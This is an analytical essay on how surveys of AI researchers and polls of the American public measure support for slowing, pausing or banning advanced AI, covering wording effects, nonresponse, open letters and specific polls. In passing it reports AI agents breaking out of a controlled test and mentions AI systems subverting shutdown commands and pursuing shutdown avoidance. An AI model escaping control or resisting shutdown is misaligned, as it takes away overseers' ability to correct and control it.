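### How fast researchers want AI to progress

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says that since 2016 the project has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published the year before at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

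Grace and colleagues asked some respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". Respondents could choose one of five speeds or "other".

AI Impacts asked about the speed of progress again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives some of the new percentages. The 2024 figure for "somewhat slower" below is the total for slower progress minus the figure for "much slower".

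| Preferred speed | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% | 34% with "much faster" |
| Much faster | 16% | 34% with "somewhat faster" |

The 2023 question did not offer AI researchers a pause, so the 35% in the first two rows does not measure support for one. The nearest answer, "much slower", attracted 5%, and even that falls short of a halt. Most of the 35% wanted "somewhat slower" progress, which might mean only that companies spend a few more months testing each model. A lobbyist could also misuse the table by adding the other three rows and claiming that 66% of researchers opposed any slowdown.

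The question is not really about government policy either. Respondents must assume that every project changes speed together, so they need not worry that a more reckless country will overtake a cautious one. The engineer in the previous section, who favoured a worldwide halt and expected an American one to make things worse, could honestly answer "much slower". So could someone who would like slower progress but thinks any attempt to enforce it would do more harm than good. The question also doesn't suit a supporter of the surgical pause, because respondents must choose one speed for the whole five years.

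The overall share favoring slower progress barely changed between the two surveys, from 35% to 34%, but the share favoring "much slower" progress nearly doubled. Support for faster progress fell from 39% to 34%, though part of that fall may come from a difference in how the shares were calculated. In 2023 Grace and colleagues left out 29 people who answered "other", whereas the 2024 shares add up to only 97%, so they may include such answers. The 2024 data were more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them, and were collected before OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test in 2026.

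The 2024 survey also shows why researchers' views on policy can't be inferred from their estimates of risk. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power, but only 34% wanted slower progress. Questions were randomly assigned, so unless the groups answering them were very different, roughly one researcher in six or more gave a risk of at least 10% and still did not choose a slower speed. Some may think that slowing down would not reduce the danger. Others may prefer a different remedy, since 72% wanted society to put more effort into safety research.

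### The researchers who did not reply

In 2023, about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part in its survey. The share of all those reached who wanted slower AI progress could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents wanted it, to about 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires some knowledge of the people who didn't reply.

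Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting only worried researchers by describing the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and offering $50 for a survey that took about sixteen minutes. They also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. The biggest difference was that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied. Women were 66% as common, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average.

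The shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the results by itself. If they made up 25% of non-respondents and 15% of respondents, and their support for slower progress was ten percentage points lower than everyone else's, correcting the imbalance would change the overall figure by less than one percentage point. Public data can't rule out a harder problem, which is that worried researchers may have replied more often than others with similar jobs and records. The invitations did link to earlier AI Impacts surveys, which had attracted plenty of attention.

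There is some evidence that the respondents were not mainly campaigners and their strongest critics, who would presumably have thought more about the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when AI would outperform people at every task, and only 10.3% had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But the same figures weaken the case for treating the respondents as experts on a moratorium, because about nine in ten had not thought a great deal about the main reason for having one.

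The 2024 response rate was even lower. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people responded to invitations sent to 19,874 addresses, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, whose work a moratorium would stop, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names.

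Most respondents to these surveys saw only some of the questions, so a headline about 2,778 researchers may rest on several hundred answers. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, which makes the results less precise without favouring either side. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and that the different versions produced similar medians.

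### Surveys that came closer to a pause

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent 92 specialists a list of 50 things that companies trying to build AGI might do to keep it safe. The specialists worked at AI labs, universities and civil-society groups, and 51 of them replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports that respondents agreed, on average, with every item, including that a lab should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

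That is support for a conditional pause by a single company. The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify what would trigger the pause, which makes it easy to agree. The response rate of 55% is excellent for a survey of specialists, but GovAI chose whom to invite, so the results describe an influential group and can't be generalized to the whole field.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in AI when society should build AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists and may have other advanced abilities. Just over half chose "as fast as possible" (23%) or "soon" (28%), while the rest chose "eventually, but not soon" (42%) or "never" (7%).

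Answers varied by profession. Waiting or never building AGI was the choice of 36% of people in industry and 49% of academics, while 75% of safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". A campaigner could therefore report much higher or lower expert support for waiting by choosing which experts to count. The smaller groups were tiny, though. Field lists ten safety researchers, but fewer than ten must have answered this question, because 75% of ten is not a whole number. The figure would fit six out of eight, for example.

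Field's recruitment also affected the balance. Most of the 1,090 people he invited were authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but he also wrote to about 100 PhD students and about 20 contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. About 10% of the people he invited responded, and he acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The answer "eventually, but not soon" is also no closer to a moratorium than "somewhat slower" is. A respondent who wants a treaty could choose it, and so could one who sees no reason to hurry.

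Cybernews, a technology news site, seems to have asked researchers the most direct question in 2026, in an online survey of 103 of them between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that nearly four in ten thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. If slowing and stopping were separate answers, somewhat more than a tenth of the researchers, or about a dozen people, chose stopping.

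A minority chose slowing and a much smaller minority chose stopping, but together they form a majority. Combining the two answers is legitimate if the headline makes clear exactly what was combined, as Sandle's summary does, but a careless reader may remember a majority for a halt. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of almost ±10 points. Cybernews also defined "researcher" broadly, including people who had only contributed to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

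No large survey seems to have measured AI researchers' support for a moratorium with a stated scope, start and end. AI Impacts would be well placed to run one because it already has researchers' addresses and could show random groups different versions of the policy.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Some people would give more weight to experts who know the arguments about AI safety. Field asked his respondents whether they knew several of the main ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

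Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

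Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But fear of AI could also lead people to read about AI safety. The few safety researchers in the sample probably account for some of the link between familiarity and concern, since they knew the terms and were far more worried than the other respondents. Field also had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their views. This is some evidence against his explanation, although people learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from studying the research.

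Grace and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This could be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who find them persuasive keep studying them. Until someone can tell which, giving extra weight to respondents who know safety research will raise measured concern, but pollsters won't know whether it makes the result more accurate. Giving extra weight to engineering skill would probably lower measured concern, because Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

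### Signatures have no denominator

A poll measures the share of respondents who chose each answer. The number of signatures on an open letter can't be converted into a share without knowing how many people read it. The 31,000 signatures on the 2023 letter would represent half of its readers if 62,000 people had read it, but only 0.5 per cent if 6.2 million had. Readers who disagreed had no way to record a "no", so they can't be distinguished from people who never heard of the letter. The count can fall only if signatories withdraw.

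One advantage of a signature over a survey answer is that it is public and may carry some risk for the signatory, so a famous scientist's signature can be good evidence that she takes the issue seriously.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories of the 2023 letter why they had signed. Many had neither expected nor advocated a pause. Some were alarmed by how fast the companies were competing and wanted to draw attention to it. Interviews with some of the early signatories can't show what share of all 31,000 felt the same way, but they do show that a signature isn't reliable evidence of support for a pause.

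In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the pace of advanced AI development. For this letter, an outsider could at least try to estimate the share of employees who signed, because companies know how many people they employ. If the companies involved had 11,000 employees in total, about 10% signed, and if they had 55,000, about 2% did. People could still disagree about which employees to count. A salesperson may know no more about training runs than an outsider, but a count of research staff alone would be smaller and harder to obtain.

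The 1,100 names show that some people inside the companies are concerned about pace, including people that surveys of conference authors tend to miss. We don't know how common that concern is there. Some employees who agreed with the letter may have kept quiet for fear of their managers, and others may have signed because their friends did. Some signatories may also not want a halt, since the letter was about pace. To find out, a researcher could send the text to a random sample of employees, promise them anonymity, let them disagree, and ask separately about a halt. Even if few responded, she would know how many had declined to answer.

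### Whether experts should count for more

The best reason to give experts more weight is that they know things that affect the answer. Part of the case for a moratorium depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive, and experts have recently judged the speed of AI progress better than the public has. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. AI experts underestimated progress, but superforecasters and the general public underestimated it by more.

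The groups still disagree about how soon AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, while the median member of the public said 2037. People who expect slower progress may see no urgent need for a halt, and might change their minds if they learned that the experts were right.

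But a good record on one kind of question does not make someone an authority on another. Superforecasters gave an earlier date, 2028, than the experts did for those same software tasks, so the specialists no longer gave the most alarming forecast. Weighting respondents by past accuracy alone would also give considerable weight to the heads of AI companies, who Todd finds were only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress. They also have more money at stake in the decision than anyone else.

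Expert opinion in general is harder to interpret because experts choose their field and have a stake in it. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults. The experts may understand the benefits better, but people who expect a technology to be good for the world are also more likely to spend their careers on it, and someone who has built a career on AI has reasons to keep believing in it. Experts may also share the same mistakes, in which case surveying more of them would not help.

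Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may be right about some of the public's fears. But most of Field's respondents knew little about two central ideas in AI safety, so technical training does not guarantee that researchers understand the concerns they dismiss. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI.

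The public has a claim to be polled because it would live with the consequences of the decision, even if it is bad at predicting them. Suppose everyone agreed that continuing AI development would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and bring cures for several diseases ten years sooner. A machine-learning professor would have no more right than a bus driver to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. Giving her opinion extra weight would treat her tolerance for risk as technical knowledge. But an answer based on a factual mistake, such as the belief that a pause would switch off the chatbot he uses for work, would serve the bus driver badly.

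It therefore makes sense to give experts extra weight on questions of fact within their field, but not on how much risk is acceptable. The factual questions span several fields. An AI researcher can estimate how much a limit on training runs would slow new models, but a specialist in Chinese industrial policy probably has a better idea of whether Beijing would comply. A pollster who wants to know whether an American halt would leave China ahead should ask both and publish their answers separately so readers can see where they disagree.

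## Wording a support-or-oppose question and comparing polls

In April 2023 two pollsters asked US adults about the same six-month pause, and one found 69% in favour while the other found 51%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far within the month. The pollsters used different wordings, offered different answer options and recruited different people, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

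### The wording tests of April 2023

The 69% came from YouGov (2023), which polled 20,810 adults on 3 April. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The question contained no argument against the pause.

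Later that month YouGov measured how much this mattered with a split-ballot experiment, in which random groups see different wordings of one question. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Support was 58% in the group that saw only the question, 61% in the group that also saw the signatories' case, and 60% in the group that saw the case for and against. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that ran its own version of the question, puts opposition in YouGov's three groups at between 19% and 23%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

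But the version with only the signatories' case closely resembled the question that had drawn 69% at the start of the month. The results of these two similar questions differed by eight points, while the three wordings within the experiment differed by only three. Something other than the arguments probably raised the earlier figure, perhaps the answer options or the respondents, who all replied on a single day when the letter was fresh news.

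Rethink Priorities changed more of the question. It mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, added that other technology leaders disagreed, and let respondents choose a neutral answer. From 2,444 adults on Prolific, an online panel, it estimated that 51% of the population supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. When YouGov gave both sides, it found 60% support and 21% opposition. A neutral answer could explain the lower support but not the higher opposition, since it can only draw people away from supporting or opposing a pause. Unless the higher opposition was due to chance, some of the gap in support comes from the weaker endorsement, the opposing argument or the panel.

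All these questions were about the same vague policy. No version specified which systems would stop, gave the possible cost of a pause, or used "ban" instead of "pause". The case against a pause was a short statement, so the results can't show how support would hold up after weeks of television advertising by both sides. Respondents also answered less than six months after ChatGPT was released. Americans in 2026 have heard far more about AI, so they may be harder to sway with one sentence, or quicker to recognise which side wrote it.

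### Agreeing by default

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, a tendency known as acquiescence bias. The psychologist Jon Krosnick estimated the size of this effect at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

Answers about slowing AI depend partly on whether the statement supports or opposes it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 US adults in mid-2023 how far they agreed with a series of statements. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, while 37% agreed with a statement opposing such regulation.

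If the same people rated both statements, the two figures can't both be sincere, because they add up to 108%. At least 8% of respondents must have agreed with both. Taking out that 8% leaves 63% for regulation that slows AI and 29% against, which is still a majority of more than two to one. (Some of the 8% may simply have misread "oppose".)

One remedy is to use both "I support" and "I oppose" statements and reverse the scores on the latter. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this for slowing AI, but averages two "I support" statements with only one "I oppose" statement. Someone who strongly agrees with all three therefore scores 5 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4, and counts as a mild supporter. The paper's measure of support for bans has three "I support" statements and no "I oppose" statement. A simpler remedy is to ask "Do you support or oppose this?", as YouGov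 and Verasight did, so that respondents can't just agree.

### Hints about what to think

People who know little about a policy often look for clues about who backs it. Verasight's phrase "some experts have proposed" is a mild clue, and YouGov's mention of 1,000 technology leaders was a stronger one. The effect of such clues depends on whom respondents trust. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, but one in five respondents trusted nobody. An expert endorsement may have no effect on those respondents or even put them off.

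Naming a politician is riskier, because the name can attract one party's supporters and repel the other's. Leaving it out gives a cleaner measure of what people think of the policy, but may poorly predict how they would react once the parties start fighting over the policy.

A single word in a poll question can give respondents a reason to support an option. Hardly anyone objects to acting "deliberately", for example. AI Impacts lists three results that the AI Policy Institute got through YouGov in 2023. Given a choice between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up, 82% chose the slow option. When the option was simply to slow down development and deployment, 72% chose it, and 62% agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". The share favouring some kind of slowdown varied by 20 points, even though the client and the polling firm were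 the same.

A Fox News poll offered an even more attractive option in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The question looks balanced because it gives a reason for each option, but even the head of an AI company could readily choose the careful approach, since it needn't involve stopping anything.

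### Answers from people with no view

Respondents also give opinions they did not have before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, after studying Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people switched sides, and so haphazardly, that he concluded a large part of the public had no real opinion and was answering more or less at random.

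In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it, but far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one.

Random answers from people with no view would do fairly little harm to a poll about a moratorium. Suppose a third of respondents have no view and split evenly, while the rest favour a pause by 70% to 30%. The poll would show 63% in favour, which understates support among people with a view. The distortion is more serious when people with no view take a hint from the question. If the informed two-thirds are evenly divided and everyone else follows a hint in favour of a pause, the poll will show 67% support.

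AI is a plausible subject for such answers because so few voters give it priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. But someone can be quite sure that nobody should build superintelligence and still worry more about paying the rent, so low priority doesn't prove that voters have no opinion.

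People with firm views may also have different things in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults an Ipsos question in October 2025, then used an AI interviewer to find out what they had been thinking about. Half agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. Of those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. What respondents were thinking about may not have caused their answers, because they may have revised their reasons afterwards, and people already hostile to AI may think of society more readily. But a poll that asks only about "AI" combines opinions about a homework helper with opinions about an economy without jobs. Changing the noun may not help. In an earlier experiment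 by GovAI, answers about whether the technology needs careful management did not depend on whether the question said "AI", "robots" or both.

To find out how many answers reflect real opinions, a pollster can ask the same people again a month later, as Converse's data allowed. This isn't possible with AIMS, because Anthis and colleagues excluded earlier participants from each new wave. The pollster can also ask about a fictitious policy, as Bishop did, and see how many people support it. A third option is to ask open questions, as in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), for which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers. A person who brings up a pause unprompted has clearly thought of it before, but many supporters won't mention it, so open answers are a poor way to measure whether a majority supports one.

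### Whether to offer a middle answer

A neutral or "not sure" answer lets people with no view say so. The argument against offering one is that people who do have a view can choose it to avoid thinking about the question. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) leaves out the neutral answer on a question about remote work for this reason, citing research by Krosnick and others on satisficing, or settling for whatever answer takes the least effort. Leaving it out makes sense for an experiment that must sort everyone into two groups, but less sense for a poll that a newspaper will report as public opinion.

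Polls about the pace of AI give some idea of which answers undecided people choose when they do give one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. The September 2026 AP-NORC poll, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, had almost no undecided respondents. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

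The headline figure is the same, but the share who want AI to go faster is four times as large in the poll with hardly any undecided answers. Fox News, which also reported few undecided voters, found that 6% thought the use of AI was moving too slowly. In AIMS, where 19% were uncertain, only 2.5% thought AI development was too slow. The comparison is rough because the polls differ in date and wording, but many of the people who say AI is moving too slowly may have no view, and a poll without a "not sure" option could badly exaggerate that group's size without changing the majority.

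### The Sanders–Casar bill

Pollsters have had a specific bill to ask about since 3 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could face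 the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

The ban may cover more than its name suggests. It applies to systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow a government, and also to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", which a model might have without being superintelligent. The pause has no fixed end date because its length depends on how fast Congress funds an agency and the agency writes its rules.

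Within about a week of the announcement, the polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support at 63% among Republicans, 70% among independents and 72% among Democrats. The story does not give the question's wording. Data for Progress (2026) described the method for an earlier AI survey, in March, as a web panel weighted to resemble likely voters, so the usual doubts about opt-in panels apply.

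Without the question's wording, readers can't tell whether respondents knew about the prison terms or the new agency, or whether they saw the sponsors' names. The 63% support among Republicans would be remarkable if the question named Sanders, a socialist. If it didn't, some of that support could disappear once Republicans learn whose bill it is.

### Recent polls side by side

Two different questions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll produced the same figure, 64%. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The other 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would wait for proof of safety. Public Citizen's description of the 64% as support for an immediate pause therefore matches the first question rather than misstating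 the second.

Respondents rated the immediate pause as one of several approaches and could support as many as they liked. The pause was supported by 64%, and "slow, heavily regulated" development by 73%. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although the two are incompatible. They may have meant that either would be better than what is happening now. The 64% is good evidence that most people find a pause acceptable, but little evidence of whether they prefer it.

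*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a newer Bryson Gillette survey. The lowest figure in the table is from *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), which asked working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals for regulating AI.

| When | Pollster | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* | 300 working adults in three states | Proposals to slow the overall pace of AI development | 38% support |
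| July–August 2025 | Verasight, for itself | 1,509 adults | "Some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", until "stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | 64% support |
| December 2025 | Fox News (Balara) | Registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
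| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill (wording not in the news report) | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast |
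| September 2026 | Bryson Gillette (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

All of these polls are American. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* introduces a database of surveys from around the world, which is a better starting point for comparing countries.

### "Too fast", "slow down", "pause" and "prohibit"

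The questions in the table measure different opinions, even though most of the results fall between 58% and 68%. AIMS asked the same group of people several of these questions in 2023, and the results varied. Of its respondents, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 71% supported regulation to slow it, 69% supported a six-month pause and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

At least 22% of respondents therefore supported slowing AI down without saying that it was going too fast. The wording of the questions partly explains this apparent contradiction. The pace question offered "fine" and "not sure" as answers, while the regulation question gave people a statement in favour of regulation to agree or disagree with, and some agreed by default. Others may have thought today's pace acceptable but still wanted a law in place before AI sped up.

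Someone who says AI is moving "too fast" is complaining about the pace, but might distrust Washington and oppose every bill on the subject. "Slow down" calls for a change of pace but usually doesn't specify who would act or how. A pause means stopping. Prohibiting superintelligence is stricter than a pause because it would be permanent, but milder because it need not affect any product that people use now. A respondent who likes the current pace could consistently support such a prohibition.

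Other questions about speed are even further from policy. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but an AI enthusiast could say the same. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. At least 42% must have held both views, perhaps because they would like a slowdown but don't expect one.

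The three-state study shows most clearly why a complaint about speed shouldn't be treated as support for a policy. Respondents generally favoured regulation, with a majority supporting 17 of the 18 proposals and 91% supporting content labelling. But support for slowing the overall pace of AI development averaged only 38%. Chance can't explain such a low figure, since even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of less than six points.

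The proposals' scope is a more likely explanation. Slowing the overall pace would hold back medical tools and office software along with the most dangerous systems, and respondents who worried about specific harms could support 17 measures aimed at those harms. Verasight asked about a pause that applied only to very capable systems, said the pause would end and mentioned experts. The surveys also sampled different people at different times. The three-state sample can't represent the country, and that survey took place well before the AI incidents of summer 2026. The 38% support doesn't mean that 62% were opposed, since some may have been neutral.

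### How to compare one poll with another

Polls are safest to compare when the same pollster has asked similar samples an identical question at different times. The wording may be biased, but the bias won't affect the measured change as long as it stays constant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, for example, reports that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% in spring 2026 to 61% later that year, while views on regulating AI hardly changed. Pollsters who asked only one of those questions would have reached very different conclusions about how opinion changed that year, depending on which one they asked.

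Even a long trend tracks answers to only one question. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that asked Americans how much they opposed or supported the development of AI. Average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks of polling. People evidently saw no conflict between supporting AI development and pausing some of it, so anyone relying on that series alone might have underestimated support for the six-month pause in 2023.

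Even small changes in wording can make a trend unreliable. YouGov (2026) found in a poll ending on 1 June that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the overall figure must have been below 71%. In its poll of 9–11 May, 71% of all respondents had said so in answer to a "similar question". The new wording might account for the whole difference, so the two polls can't establish that concern fell in those three weeks.

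Bryson Gillette's two surveys don't show whether opposition to superhuman AI rose or fell, because their questions offered different options. In 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is proven safe, including 30% who said "never." A year later, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Comparing that with the 64% would suggest that opposition fell by six points, while comparing it with the 30% would suggest that it almost doubled. People who wanted to wait for proof of safety had their own option in 2025, but in 2026 they had to choose "support" or "oppose," or choose neither. The samples also changed, from all adults to registered voters.

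Readers often discount polls from interested sponsors, who can choose the question and withhold unfavourable results. Choosing the question has a far larger effect than withholding results from polls that ask the same question. Suppose true support is 55% and a campaign asks the same question in five random samples of 1,000, then publishes only the best result. The published figure will typically be about 57%. Results from the AI Policy Institute's three questions of 2023 ranged from 62% to 82%, and a sponsor who wanted the largest number could lead with the "slowly and deliberately" question.

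Sponsors' interests are harder to detect in questions about pace, perhaps because the standard wording leaves sponsors little room to change the question. Gold describes a September survey for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Only half of respondents said AI was moving too fast, well below the figure from AP-NORC, which was not campaigning on the issue. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* mentions a Politico survey in which just 44% said so. These polls may have offered different answer options or reached different kinds of voters.

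An analyst with enough polls can try to adjust for such differences by recording each poll's wording, answer options, sample and sponsor, then estimating how much each feature tends to raise or lower support. YouGov's experiment, for example, suggests that a one-sided argument adds about three points. She could take three points off Verasight's 67% because of its reference to experts, but that assumes a brief mention in 2025 has the same effect as a longer argument about a different policy had in 2023. If she has only a handful of polls and they differ in half a dozen ways, she can't separate the effects, and she would learn more from one new split-ballot experiment than from adjusting the existing results.

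Averaging headline numbers is misleading when the polls asked different questions. The 38% for slowing AI, Verasight's 67%, the Future of Life Institute's 64%, Data for Progress's 68%, AP-NORC's 64% and Bryson Gillette's 58% in 2026 average 60%, but that figure doesn't measure support for any one policy. Adding more polls wouldn't help, since the average would move towards whichever question pollsters ask most often. Pew's 63%, AP-NORC's 64% and Fox News's 60% can reasonably be averaged because all three asked roughly whether AI is moving too fast. The result, about 62%, estimates how many people think it is.

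### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's poll

A poll from early 2026 shows how to check an accusation of bias. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines several online surveys to argue that voters see AI as part of an economy rigged against them. In March the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attacked the work in *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF has its own position, which is that technology that increases productivity raises living standards even though it eliminates some jobs, and that the government should help displaced workers find new ones.

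ITIF is right that the report has a partisan purpose. Its closing slides compare over 1,000 videos by how much they raise support for Democrats. One script claims, without a source, that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says no credible research comes near that figure. But the videos were part of separate experiments, so a false claim in one can't bias the answers of people who never saw it.

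The complaint about false choices also mostly holds. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. A government could do both, and lost jobs sound much worse than lower profits. However, the question was less lopsided than ITIF's readers would think, because ITIF's quotation leaves out the best argument for the companies' side, that the incentives would help America "outcompete the rest of the world".

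ITIF wrongly accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy that uses technology to "further stack the deck". Those words come from the summary of Blue Rose's report, and nothing in the published questions suggests that respondents saw them. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked whether the country is rigged for the elite or "mostly fair". It asked its AI questions in separate surveys in January and March.

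The charge that Blue Rose mixes up worry about prices with worry about AI has more merit. The summary says voters see "one unified threat", but no published question tests that. The summary also misdescribes a result that ITIF overlooked. It says 57% of Americans find the world too fast to keep up with, but the only matching question in the report is about the pace of AI.

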